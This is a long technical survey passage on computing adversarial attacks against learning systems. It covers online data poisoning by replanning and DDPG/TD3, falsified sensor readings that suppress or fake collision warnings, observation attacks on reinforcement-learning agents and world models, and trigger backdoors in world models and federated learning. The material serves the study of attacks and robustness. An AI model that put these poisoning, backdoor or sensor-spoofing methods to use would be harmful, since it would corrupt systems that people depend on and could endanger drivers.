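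With n = 60 and m = 30 the exponent is 150, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. The theorem gives only this rate of growth because it omits a constant that depends on n and m. It also does not cover a victim with a deterministic update, because the new weights then have no probability density. A white-box attacker knows the formula for the update rule and may be able to exploit its structure, as the Riccati recursion does for linear dynamics.

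An attacker needs good inputs more than it needs an accurate value function. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989) claimed that the same bounds apply to finding a nearly optimal policy. In their errata, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) call this claim "most likely" true but admit that their short argument does not establish it.

Nonlinear programming avoids the grid because it works on one plan at a time. In the formulation by Lessard and colleagues, the unknowns in a plan of T steps are T lists of features and T lists of weights. A 20-step plan against the learner with 30 weights and 30 features has 20 × 60 = 1,200 variables before any reduction to two dimensions. The network in the classic Atari-playing DQN has roughly 1.7 million weights, so a 20-step plan against it has about 34 million variables for the weights alone, linked by as many equality constraints. A full matrix showing how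 each new weight depends on each old one would have 2.9 trillion entries for a single step.

The attacker can reduce the number of unknowns by simulating the victim's updates instead of treating the weights as variables. If it alters only rewards, one per step, a 20-step plan has just 20 unknowns. But testing each plan then requires simulating 20 updates, and the objective is a far more complicated function of the remaining unknowns. Against a fixed policy, the 1.7 million weights are constants, so the attacker has to plan only for the environment.

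### Long horizons

Lessard and colleagues' solver took more time to compute longer attacks. When they reduced the learning rate for one task from 0.4 to 0.02 and then 0.001, the shortest attack grew from 3 steps to 75 and then 1,499, and the computing time on a laptop rose from 0.013 seconds to 0.14 and then 59. A harder task took 2,570 steps and 310 seconds. They had already used the two-dimensional structure to shrink the problem. Solving the continuous version took only two to four seconds, whatever the learning rate, but turning its solution back into separate training examples is not straightforward.

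Solvers usually follow gradients, which measure how the attacker's objective responds to a small change in each input. To find the effect of an early input on the final weights, the attacker has to multiply the effects of all the updates in between. For a least-squares victim with one weight, each update multiplies an earlier change by 1 − ηx². If η = 0.1 and x = 1, this factor is 0.9, and after 100 updates only 0.003% of the change remains. The last input therefore affects the final weight almost 40,000 times as much as the input 100 steps earlier, which makes it hard for a solver to adjust both well.

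In a neural network, an update can also magnify earlier changes, because the error it minimises may curve downwards in some directions. A change that grows by a factor of 1.1 per update is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 updates. Small mistakes in the attacker's model of the victim grow at the same rate. Even for least squares, Lessard and colleagues warn that small numerical errors accumulate when the controller carries out a long sequence without checking the victim's weights.

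Computing gradients through training also takes a lot of memory, because the standard method works backwards through the stored weights of every step. At four bytes per weight, one copy of 1.7 million weights takes up 6.8 megabytes. Storing a copy for each update is manageable for 20 updates but takes 6.8 terabytes for a million. The attacker can store fewer steps and recompute the rest, but this takes more computing time.

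The bound by Chow and Tsitsiklis also depends on the horizon. Raising the discount factor α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times longer and multiplies the quantity in brackets by 100. With an exponent of 150, the bound grows by a factor of 10³⁰⁰.

### Jumps between actions

A victim that always takes the action with the highest Q-value responds abruptly to an attack. Suppose its Q-values in some state are 0.50 for "left" and 0.48 for "right", and its learning rate is 0.1. The attacker adds δ to a reward for going right, which raises the Q-value of "right" by 0.1δ. If nothing else changes the Q-values, the victim's next choice in that state switches from left to right only when δ exceeds 0.2. After the switch, the victim visits different states and learns from different data.

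In Zhu's example of an attack on a bandit, the attacker minimizes the sum of δ² for each change δ to a reward and a fixed penalty each time the victim picks an arm other than the target. A small change from δ = 0 increases the δ² term but doesn't alter the victim's choice, unless two arms are almost tied. A gradient-based solver that starts at δ = 0 will therefore leave the rewards unchanged.

The attacker can remove these jumps by choosing in advance which action the victim will take at each step, then searching for the smallest changes that produce those actions. But it has to repeat the search for every sequence of actions, and with four actions and 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. The same jumps occur when an attacker falsifies the observations of a trained DQN, whereas the output of a policy that sets a steering angle can change smoothly.

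Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, study simple classes of nonlinear systems, including some hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete switches. They prove that basic questions about stability and controllability are either computationally intractable or undecidable (no algorithm answers them correctly in every case). Controllability concerns whether any inputs can bring the system to a desired state. For an attacker, the corresponding question is whether any attack can work, regardless of the effort required.

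### Chance and hidden state

When a victim explores at random or receives random rewards, the attacker has to estimate the expected cost of its changes by averaging over possible futures.

A replay buffer adds more randomness. If the victim draws 32 past steps from a buffer of 10,000, there are more than 10⁹² possible draws at each update, and the attacker can simulate only a small sample of them. The buffer can also make up most of the attack state. A million stored images of 84 × 84 pixels amount to about seven billion numbers, far more than the network's weights.

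A white-box attacker may see all of this, but many attackers see only the victim's actions. They have to choose each input while uncertain about what the victim has learned, which makes their problem a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that in finite environments with full observation, computing an optimal policy takes polynomial time, although many parallel processors probably cannot speed it up much. With partial observation over a limited number of steps, the paper shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all problems in NP.

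Accepting a slightly worse policy does not necessarily make the problem easier. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for some variants of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum. For other variants, such an algorithm would imply that complexity classes widely believed to be different are the same. An attacker may still find a good policy quickly, but without a guarantee of how good it is.

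### Unknown dynamics

Zhu's 2019 talk bounds the extra cost to an attacker who knows the victim but has to estimate the distribution of its data from t past items. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, but the amount of data needed to keep it below a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of different items that can occur. Thirty yes-or-no features allow about a billion different items. This is only an upper bound, and an attacker who can assume some structure in the data may need far less.

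An attacker that learns by trial and error can collect experience from as many runs against a fixed policy as its resources allow, because the policy is the same after every trial. A victim that is still learning changes during the trial, and the attacker cannot undo what the victim has learned. To practise, the attacker needs a copy of the victim that it can reset, or a substitute that learns in a similar way.

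### What the theorems cover

All the hardness theorems above are worst-case results. They show that no fast algorithm, or no algorithm at all, solves every problem in a class, but many individual problems in the class may be easy. Problems can be hard even for a linear system. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *NP-Hardness of Some Linear Control Design Problems*, prove that finding a linear control rule that stabilises a linear system is NP-hard if the rule's coefficients must stay within given bounds. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) introduces this theory.

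None of these theorems is specifically about a deep reinforcement learning victim. Some still apply to attacks on one, because an attacker who can replace the victim's actions at will controls the environment and can ignore the victim's policy. Any Markov decision process can then arise as an attack problem, including the hardest cases in the proofs by Chow and Tsitsiklis and by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. In these cases the difficulty comes entirely from the environment, so it would be the same if the victim followed a short list of rules. The theorems do not establish how much difficulty a deep network's weights and training add.

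## Searching for attacks with nonlinear programming and repeated replanning

An attacker who cannot compute the optimal attack can still look for a good one. Model predictive control keeps the search manageable by limiting how far ahead the attacker plans. Chen and Zhu used it against a forecaster of a nonlinear series. Zhang and colleagues combined it with nonlinear programming for online data poisoning, where training items arrive one at a time and the attacker can alter each one before the victim learns from it.

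### The method step by step

Let θ be the victim's weights, z the item that has just arrived, and a the altered item that the attacker passes on in its place. The victim then updates its weights to f(θ, a). The attacker pays g(θ, z, a), which combines the victim's distance from the attacker's goal with the size of the change. At every step t the attacker does the following:

1. It estimates the distribution of future data from the items it has seen so far.
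2. It draws one possible future from this estimate.
3. It ignores all costs beyond the next h steps, where h is the horizon.
4. It searches for the altered items a(t), …, a(t+h−1) that minimise the sum of γ^(τ−t) g(θ(τ), z(τ), a(τ)) for τ = t, …, t+h−1, subject to θ(τ+1) = f(θ(τ), a(τ)).
5. It passes a(t) to the victim, discards the rest of the plan, and starts again when the next item arrives.

If the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by ε in total, and the cost per step lies between 0 and C, planning with the estimate adds at most γCε/(1 − γ)² to the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 9,900Cε. The total cost of an attack cannot exceed 100C, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. For a data set of 1,000 different items, the theorem by Zhang and colleagues guarantees such an ε with 95% confidence only after about 14 million observations. Their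 attackers did well on real data after seeing 1,000 observations in advance, so the guarantee is far too pessimistic to explain the results.

A plan based on a single sampled future may rely on items that never arrive. Noise does not affect the attacker's best rule in the linear-quadratic case, but this is not guaranteed when the victim is nonlinear. The attacker could average over several futures by solving a larger problem, although Zhang and colleagues found that one future was enough. The plan is also a fixed list of changes, so a later change cannot depend on data that has yet to arrive. Replanning lets the attacker respond once the data arrives, but the plan does not take this into account.

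Shortening the planning horizon removes the reason to prepare for gains beyond it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the steps after the first 20 carry 82% of the total discount weight in an endless run, and those after the first 80 still carry 45%.

### What the solver does with a nonconvex problem

Zhang and colleagues solved the planning problems with IPOPT, a solver that Andreas Wächter and Lorenz Biegler described in 2006. It uses an interior-point method, which keeps variables strictly inside their limits by adding a penalty that grows without bound near each limit. For a variable v that must stay above 0, the penalty is −μ ln v. The solver finds an approximate solution for one value of the weight μ, then reduces μ and continues from that solution, which can then move closer to a limit if the best answer is at that limit.

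The victim's update rule enters as equality constraints, which need to hold only when IPOPT finishes. In an early iteration, the planned weights may differ from those that the planned data would produce. At each iteration, IPOPT approximates the constraints as linear and the objective as quadratic, then solves a set of linear equations to get a step. It shortens the step if necessary, until the step sufficiently reduces either the violation of the constraints or the objective. In a nonconvex problem, the quadratic approximation may curve downwards, so that the equations give a step towards a maximum. IPOPT then adds enough upward curvature to prevent this.

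The solver stops when the derivatives at the current plan show no small change that would improve it, but those derivatives can't reveal whether a better plan exists elsewhere. For example, if the least-squares victim has a single weight of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and y = 1, an input x changes the weight to 1 + 0.1x − 0.1x². If the clean item is x = 1 and the attacker wants the new weight to be 0.8, both x = 2 and x = −1 achieve this. With a cost of (x − 1)² for changing the item, the first has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 4.

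If the solver starts from x = 1, the linear approximation points to x = 3. That would double the violation and raise the cost, so the solver halves the step and reaches x = 2. If it starts from x = 0, the approximation points to x = −2, and half the step leads to x = −1. The solver stops there because no nearby input gives a weight of 0.8, and the attack's cost is four times as high as necessary. Restarting from several points makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. The solver can also fail to find any plan that satisfies the constraints.

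### How far ahead to look

With h = 1, the attacker minimizes only the cost of the current step, so the plan is the greedy attack. We can calculate the effect of a longer horizon with the Riccati recursion for the one-parameter victim that adds 0.1 times a training signal to its parameter at each step. The recursion gives the attacker's first push for any h, and the total cost if the attacker replans with that horizon at every step.

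| Steps planned (h) | First push | Total cost (squared pushes plus squared remaining distances) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.099 | 50.25 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 25.86 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 12.65 |
| 10 | 0.733 | 9.89 |
| 20 | 0.919 | 9.52 |
| No limit (optimal) | 0.951 | 9.51 |

Planning 10 steps ahead brings the cost within 4% of the optimum, and planning 20 steps ahead brings it within 0.1%. A slower victim would require a longer planning horizon.

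A greedy attack also depends on whether the cost function uses the victim's weights from before or after the update. If it uses the weights from before, changing the current data item cannot reduce the current cost, so the greedy attacker leaves the data alone. Zhang and colleagues defined the cost this way for logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, but used the updated weights for their other victim, a clustering algorithm.

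In a test on simulated data, the clustering algorithm had to find the centres of two groups of numbers, −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. Over 500 items, the attacker's discounted total cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 with the greedy attack and 1,265 with replanning at h = 100. The greedy attacker altered each item slightly, never enough to overcome the pull of the clean data. The planning attacker made large changes at first, then small ones to hold the estimates in place.

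An attacker who knew all 500 items in advance had a total cost of 1,256, so not knowing future items raised the cost by less than 1%. But that attacker also used IPOPT, so 1,256 may be only a local optimum.

Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real data, with up to 30 features per item and 300 items per run. They chose h so that all 300 plans together took no more than 24 hours on a desktop processor, or just under five minutes per plan. In seven tests they could use h = 80, and the attack matched the one that knew the future. In the other three, h had to be 20, and the attack behaved like a mixture of the greedy and optimal ones. An attacker trained with DDPG did better in those three tests.

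Those three tests all used logistic regression with 25 or 30 features. A clustering test on images of handwritten digits also had 30 features, with two centres to track, but the solver could plan 80 steps ahead (h = 80) within the time limit. An 80-step plan for that victim has 7,200 variables, while a 20-step plan against logistic regression with 30 features has 1,200. The form of the update rule can therefore affect solving time more than the number of variables does.

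### Delaying a collision warning

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) uses replanning to attack a system that warns drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle ahead. A camera and a radar both measure the distance and relative speed of that vehicle. A Kalman filter turns these noisy measurements into a running estimate by predicting the next state and then correcting the prediction towards the new measurements. The warning light is green if the estimated gap is steady or growing. If the gap is closing, the light is yellow when the gap is longer than a safe distance and red when it is shorter. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the safe distance is about 25 m.

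The attacker knows the filter's parameters and falsifies only the camera's measurements, which must stay within plausible limits. It wants certain lights during a target interval and the original lights before that interval. At each step it predicts future measurements by running the dynamics without noise. It then minimises the sum of squared changes plus a very heavy penalty for missing the desired lights.

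The filter is linear in the measurements, but the region of estimates that trigger a red light has a curved edge, which makes the problem nonconvex. Ma and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line inside the region. The solver can then find the global optimum of this simplified problem, which excludes some attacks that would have worked.

They tested the attack on measurements recorded in the driving simulator CARLA at 20 steps per second. The modelled driver brakes 1.2 seconds after the light turns red and treats yellow and green alike. In the first scenario, a car travelling at 27 m/s approaches another at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the light turns red at step 98 and the driver brakes when the gap is 14.57 m, more than the 12.76 m needed to avoid a crash. The attacker tries to keep the light green for steps 98 to 107, which would delay braking until the gap is 9.58 m and cause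 a crash.

In the second scenario, the car ahead is pulling away and another car follows 7 m behind. The attacker wants a red light for steps 100 to 139, which would make the driver brake for two seconds. If the driver behind does not react, the gap closes by 7.84 m and the cars collide.

The baseline is an attacker that Ma and colleagues call greedy. It pushes the camera's distance and speed measurements to the permitted extreme at every step, so it is cruder than an attacker that plans with h = 1. Lead time in the table is how long before the target interval the attacker may start altering measurements.

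| Scenario | Lead time | Attack | Wrong lights in target interval | Lights changed before it | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed warning | 1.25 s | Planned | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4,400 |
| | | Greedy | 0 of 10 | 23 | 130,000 |
| | 5 s | Planned | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4,400 |
| | | Greedy | 0 of 10 | 96 | 290,000 |
| False alarm | 1.25 s | Planned | 1 of 40 | 14 | 76,000 |
| | | Greedy | 0 of 40 | 25 | 170,000 |
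| | 5 s | Planned | 1 of 40 | 58 | 180,000 |
| | | Greedy | 0 of 40 | 98 | 350,000 |

With no lead time, the planned attack missed one light in the first scenario and three in the second. Three misses are enough to prevent the second collision, because braking for 1.85 seconds closes only 6.7 m of the 7 m gap.

The greedy attack produced every desired light once it had some lead time, so planning mainly reduced the size of the changes and the side effects. When suppressing the warning, the greedy attack turned yellow lights green too early, which the modelled driver would ignore. But the sum of its squared changes was about 30 times that of the planned attack with 1.25 seconds of lead time, and about 66 times with 5 seconds. In the false alarm, the greedy attack turned green lights red before the target interval, whereas the planned attack only turned them yellow.

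In the first scenario, the attack's success rose abruptly as the perturbation budget increased. When the attacker could change each measurement by at most 14 (in metres or metres per second), it produced none of the ten green lights. With a limit of 16 it produced four, and with 18 it produced all ten. The attacker also had to start earlier when the limit was tighter.

These results assume that the attacker can write false numbers directly into the camera's output. The false alarm result also relies on a recording with no braking, although the driver would start to brake at step 124 and the attack continues until step 139. By then the relative speed would have changed by about 3 m/s, which the attacker would also have to hide.

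### Learning a model to plan with

An attacker of a robot's controller may have no equations for how the robot moves, whereas the equations of a Kalman filter are known. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) therefore have the attacker first learn a model of the environment's dynamics, then use it to find perturbations that bring the agent closer to a chosen failure state. They tested this attack on deep agents with continuous actions in the Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid tasks of the MuJoCo physics simulator. They report that it was much more effective and efficient than model-free attacks at lowering the agents' performance and driving them into unsafe states.

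Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, developed a similar attack, with Weng as a co-author, for teams of trained agents that share a reward. The attacker chooses a false observation s + Δ to

minimise the distance between f(s, a) and s_fail, where a = π(s + Δ)

with Δ inside the perturbation budget. The policy π receives the false observation, while the learned dynamics f start from the true state s. The attacker repeatedly adjusts Δ in the direction that most reduces the distance and moves it back inside the budget whenever it strays outside. As with IPOPT, this leads only to a point that small changes do not improve.

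This attack is greedy because it plans only one step ahead. The attacker accounts for longer-term effects by choosing a failure state that leads to poor performance. An expert can specify this state, or the attacker can use the state that followed the lowest reward in its data. Pham and colleagues found that the second option often worked as well as the first or better.

The attack worked even with a crude model. In Ant, a simulated walking robot that four agents control together, the attack was about as strong with a model trained on 200,000 samples in one pass as with one trained on a million samples in 100 passes. The short plan probably helps, because it leaves no later steps in which prediction errors can build up. Perturbing the observations of just one of the four agents made the robot flip over after 440 steps. Across their tests, Pham and colleagues report that team reward fell by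 a factor of up to eight or nine.

The attacker still has to differentiate through the victims' policies, which requires white-box access. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) replaces the policy with a surrogate and learns the dynamics from recorded demonstrations, without querying the victim. At each control step, the attacker improves the false observation through a fixed number of gradient updates, delivers it, and starts a new search. The surrogate removes the need for white-box access, but an attack that works on it may fail on the real controller.

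### Victims that plan with a model of their own

Some deep agents contain a world model, a learned simulator that they use to predict the results of their actions. Many of these agents replan at every step, as the attacker does. Several attacks published in 2026 work by corrupting the predictions that the victim's planner relies on. *TRAP* (2026) targets the ranking of imagined futures. The agent acts on the future that scores best, so an attacker can change the action by changing the ranking.

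The attack in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) slightly alters images to shift the dynamics the world model predicts. The attacker chooses the shift so that a target policy becomes optimal in the altered model. An agent that plans or trains inside that model then adopts the target policy, even though its optimisation works correctly.

World models also complicate the attack state because many carry a compressed memory from one frame to the next. Even if the victim's weights are fixed, the attacker has to track this memory as well as the environment. *CIVA* (2026) studies how perturbations accumulate in it. *WMAttack* (2026) argues for testing attacks in a closed loop, in which the agent's altered actions determine what it sees next. A perturbation that changes the action on a recorded frame may have little effect a few steps later, or a much larger one.

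### Paying for a plan at every step

Replanning requires a new search for every input. The collision-warning attacker has 0.05 seconds between measurements, whereas Zhang and colleagues set a time limit almost 6,000 times as long for each plan in their real-data tests. The Kalman filter is much easier to attack than a deep agent, because it estimates only six numbers and has a convex surrogate, but the attacker of a deep agent that acts 20 times a second would also have only 0.05 seconds for each search.

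An attacker can save time by searching over fewer variables. *CIVA* attacks the agent's value network during sample runs, records the resulting gradients, and extracts a small set of directions from them. The attacker then combines these directions instead of adjusting every pixel separately. This requires access to the value network, and the search can miss a better perturbation that no combination of these directions can produce.

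*When the World Lies* (2026) describes an attack whose computation is done during training. The victim plans by sampling many action sequences, simulating each in its world model, keeping those that score best, and drawing new samples close to them. The victim has no policy network to corrupt, so the attacker trains the world model to respond to a trigger, a pattern in the observations. When the trigger appears, the planner ranks highest a sequence that begins with the attacker's chosen action. Sorting and discarding candidates is not smooth, so the attacker trains against a differentiable approximation of the planner.

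This attacker has nothing left to compute once the victim is in use, but it must have controlled the training of the victim's world model. An attacker without that access can still do most of the computing in advance by training its own policy to map each attack state directly to a change.

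## Training an attacker with DDPG and its successors

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint. *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for simulated physics tasks. It also suits an attacker, whose policy takes the attack state x as input and outputs a perturbation u. The reward is the negative of the attack cost, −g(x, u), so maximizing the return minimizes the discounted cost.

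Q-learning is impractical for training the attacker because it has to find the action with the highest Q-value at every step. Even if the attacker can only lower, keep or raise each of 30 features, it has 3³⁰ options for every data item, or about 200 trillion. DDPG avoids this search by training a second network to output the action.

### How DDPG trains an attack policy

The policy network μ(x), also called the actor, computes a perturbation from the attack state. The value network Q(x, u), or critic, estimates the attacker's return if it makes the change u in state x and follows μ from then on. Both start with random weights, and the attacker then repeats these steps:

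1. It computes μ(x), adds random noise so as to try something new, and applies the result u to the victim.
2. It stores x, u, the reward r and the next attack state x′ in a replay buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each one: y = r + γ Q′(x′, μ′(x′)).
4. It adjusts the value network to reduce the average of (Q(x, u) − y)² over the batch.
5. It adjusts the weights of the policy network in the direction given by the batch average of [slope of Q(x, u) in u, at u = μ(x)] × [slope of μ(x) in the weights].
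6. It moves the target networks Q′ and μ′ slightly towards Q and μ.

The product in step 5 is the policy gradient. The one-parameter victim from the earlier linear example shows how it works. With x as the victim's distance from the target and no discounting, the return from a push u followed by optimal pushes is

Q(x, u) = −(u² + 10.51 (x + 0.1u)²)

The victim starts at x = −1. If the policy network's output there is 0, the slope of Q with respect to u is about 2.1, so step 5 increases the push. The slope falls to zero at u = 0.951, which is the optimal first push. In practice the attacker has only the value network's approximation of Q, and it uses only the slope of that approximation at the policy's current output.

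The target networks Q′ and μ′ are slowly updated copies of the two main networks. Without them, every update to the value network would also shift the target it is trained to match, and learning can diverge. After each update, Lillicrap and colleagues replaced every weight θ′ of a copy with 0.001θ + 0.999θ′, where θ is the matching weight in the main network. At that rate, a copy takes about 700 updates to close half the gap to a main network that has stopped changing. When they removed the target networks, learning was very poor in many of their tasks.

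The replay buffer held a million steps, and each training batch contained 64 of them, drawn at random because consecutive steps resemble each other. The noise in step 1 was correlated over time, so that several pushes in a row went the same way, which helps to move objects with momentum. The last layer of the policy network keeps each output between −1 and 1. To stay within its perturbation budget, an attacker can multiply these outputs by the budget and clip the result after adding noise.

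### What TD3 changes

DDPG tends to overestimate returns. Suppose two perturbations are equally good, and the estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.5 too high on average. Step 5 pushes the policy towards actions that the value network overrates, even though DDPG never compares all actions. Step 3 then builds the overestimate into the targets for earlier states.

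Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this overestimation bias arises under basic assumptions and measure it on two simulated legged robots. They warn of a feedback loop in which an inaccurate value network rates poor actions too highly and the next policy update reinforces those actions. *HypEMBER* (2026) likewise links DDPG's unstable learning to errors that pass from the value network to the policy. An attacker trained with DDPG may therefore keep making large changes that have little effect on the victim.

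Their algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ min[ Q₁′(x′, μ′(x′) + ε), Q₂′(x′, μ′(x′) + ε) ]

In the example above, the lower of the two estimates would be 0.5 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the error spreads less. The small random number ε makes the value networks give similar actions similar values. Without it, the policy could settle on a narrow peak in the estimates caused only by approximation error. TD3 also updates the policy and the target networks only once for every two updates of the value networks, which gives the estimates time to improve before the policy relies on them.

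The table shows the highest average return over ten training runs of a million steps each, on four simulated robots. The middle column shows DDPG with TD3's network design and settings but without TD3's three changes.

| Robot | DDPG | DDPG, retuned | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 |

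Most of TD3's improvement over DDPG on HalfCheetah came from retuning, but on Ant it was essential to use the lower of two value estimates. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed that step from TD3, the average return at the end of training fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and rose slightly on HalfCheetah. An attacker therefore can't assume that TD3 will beat a well-tuned DDPG by much on a new problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists TD7, from 2024, as a further derivative of DDPG.

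### Probing the victim without its formula

DDPG needs only records of what the attacker did and what happened next. None of the six steps uses the formula for the victim's dynamics f, whereas a nonlinear programming solver needs f as a constraint and usually needs its derivatives as well. So the victim's code can contain branches, random draws or sorting, as long as the attacker can run it and observe the result.

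The attacker still has to observe the attack state, which includes the victim's weights if the victim is learning. The attacker's reward usually depends on those weights too. Zhang and colleagues write that DDPG applies to black-box attacks because it does not need f, but the policy network in their online-poisoning study takes the victim's weights as input. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), which uses TD3 to attack learners that update after every data item, calls this a grey-box setting. An attacker who sees only the victim's behaviour would have to estimate the weights or train on a history of observations.

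Probing also takes many trials. Lillicrap and colleagues solved nearly all their tasks within 2.5 million steps, which they considered few. If an attack lasts 300 steps, that is more than 8,000 complete attacks. The attacker therefore has to practise in a simulation if the victim is still learning.

*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) describes such a simulator. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. The attacker controls some of the devices and wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. The state consists of the shared model's weights and the list of the attacker's devices that the server has selected for the current round. According to the paper, learning during the real training is unlikely to work because the attacker gets too few opportunities and too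 little feedback. The attacker instead trains a policy in the simulator with TD3 or a similar algorithm, then applies it to the real system. The simulator uses the attacker's own data to imitate the data on the other devices, so the attack's success depends on how accurate that imitation is.

After training, the attacker computes each perturbation with a single pass through the policy network. With the layer sizes used by Lillicrap and colleagues (400 and 300 units), an attack state of 60 numbers and an output of 30, a pass requires about 150,000 multiplications and takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. Unlike a fixed plan, the policy also responds to data that arrives during the attack. But if the problem changes, for example because the attacker chooses another target or the victim changes its learning rate, the attacker has to train again, unless it varied these quantities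 during training and included them in the attack state.

### The online-poisoning experiments

Zhang and colleagues compared a DDPG attacker with the replanning attacker that used nonlinear programming. The DDPG policy took the victim's weights and the newly arrived data item as its state and returned an altered item. They trained the policy before the attack, in a simulation that drew future items from an estimate of the data distribution, and used it at every step without retraining. The simulation ran the victim's known update rule, so the study did not test DDPG against a victim with unknown dynamics.

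In the synthetic task, where the attacker pushes two cluster centres apart, DDPG did almost exactly as well as replanning.

| Attack | Discounted total cost over 500 items |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| DDPG | 1,267 |
| Replanning with nonlinear programming | 1,265 |
| Full knowledge of future data | 1,256 |

DDPG achieved 99.5% of the fully informed attacker's reduction, while the greedy attack achieved 11%. However, the attack state in this task has only three numbers: the two centres and the new item.

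The ten tests on real data were larger. The victims were logistic regression, which has one weight per feature, and k-means clustering, which adjusts the coordinates of k cluster centres. Zhang and colleagues reduced any data set with more than 30 features to 30 features and drew the victim's starting weights and the attacker's target at random. The last column gives the number of steps the replanning attacker looked ahead.

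| Victim | Data set | Features used | Numbers the victim adjusts | Steps planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Banknotes | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| | Breast cancer | 9 | 9 | 80 |
| | Fetal heart recordings | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| | Sonar | 30 (of 60) | 30 | 20 |
| | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30 (of 784) | 30 | 20 |
| k-means | User knowledge | 6 | 12 | 80 |
| | Breast cancer | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| | Seeds | 8 | 24 | 80 |
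| | Hand posture | 11 | 55 | 80 |
| | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30 (of 784) | 60 | 80 |

The replanning attacker had up to 24 hours of computing time, which is how long it took to train the DDPG policy. DDPG had a lower cost than replanning in the three tests where this limit allowed only 20-step plans, and a slightly higher cost in most of the other seven.

The cost curves for logistic regression suggest why 20 steps were too few. The successful attackers made large changes early, and for about the first 50 steps their cumulative cost rose above the cost of not attacking. After that it fell much faster. A 20-step plan ends before most of that drop in cost, whereas DDPG's value network estimates the return over the whole future.

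The result therefore depends on the time limit and the length of the attack. With more time or a faster solver, replanning might have won all ten tests. At the same speed per plan, replanning for an attack on 3,000 items would take ten days, while the DDPG attacker would still take about 24 hours. Replanning for an attack on 30 items would take 2.4 hours.

None of the victims was a deep reinforcement learning agent. The largest adjusted 60 numbers with a simple formula, and nothing it did affected the data it received. If an attacker fed all 1.7 million weights of the Atari-playing DQN into a policy network with 400 units in its first layer, that layer alone would have 680 million weights. To attack a deep agent, an attacker would have to summarise the victim's weights in far fewer numbers, and this study provides no evidence of how well that works.

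### The price of not knowing the data

Zhang and colleagues also state their bound on the cost of estimating the data distribution in terms of the number of observations. Suppose the data contain N different items, the attacker has seen n independent observations, and the cost per step lies between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that is optimal for the estimated data has an expected cost on the true data that exceeds the optimum by no more than

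(2γC / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2^(N+1) / δ) / (2n) )

The proof first bounds the total error in the estimated probabilities. This error is the largest of 2^N sums, one for each way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of the N errors. Each sum is an average over the n observations, so it is unlikely to be large. Requiring all 2^N sums to be small at once adds the term in N to the logarithm. Zhang and colleagues then show how far such an error can change the cost of any fixed policy. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the largest possible total cost, and the other from adding up the errors over all future steps.

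The experiments used γ = 0.99 and 1,000 observations collected in advance. With δ = 0.1 and N = 2, the smallest N for which there is anything to estimate, the bound is about 927C. This is more than nine times the largest possible gap between two attacks, 100C. For 1,000 different items, the bound rises to about 11,700C.

Zhu presented this theorem in his 2019 talk on a slide that begins "It's OK to estimate". Quadrupling the data halves the bound, but even with N = 2 the attacker would need about 86,000 observations to reduce it to 100C. With 1,000 observations, the bound is too loose to be informative about the experiment. The evidence that estimating the data did little harm comes from the measured costs.

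The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds the optimal policy for the estimated data, which DDPG does not guarantee. For data with continuous features, Zhang and colleagues cite a standard estimator whose error shrinks as n^(−s/(d+2s)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of features, and s measures how smooth the distribution is. With d = 30 and s = 2, the exponent is −1/17, so halving the error takes about 131,000 times as much data.

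### How learned attackers fail

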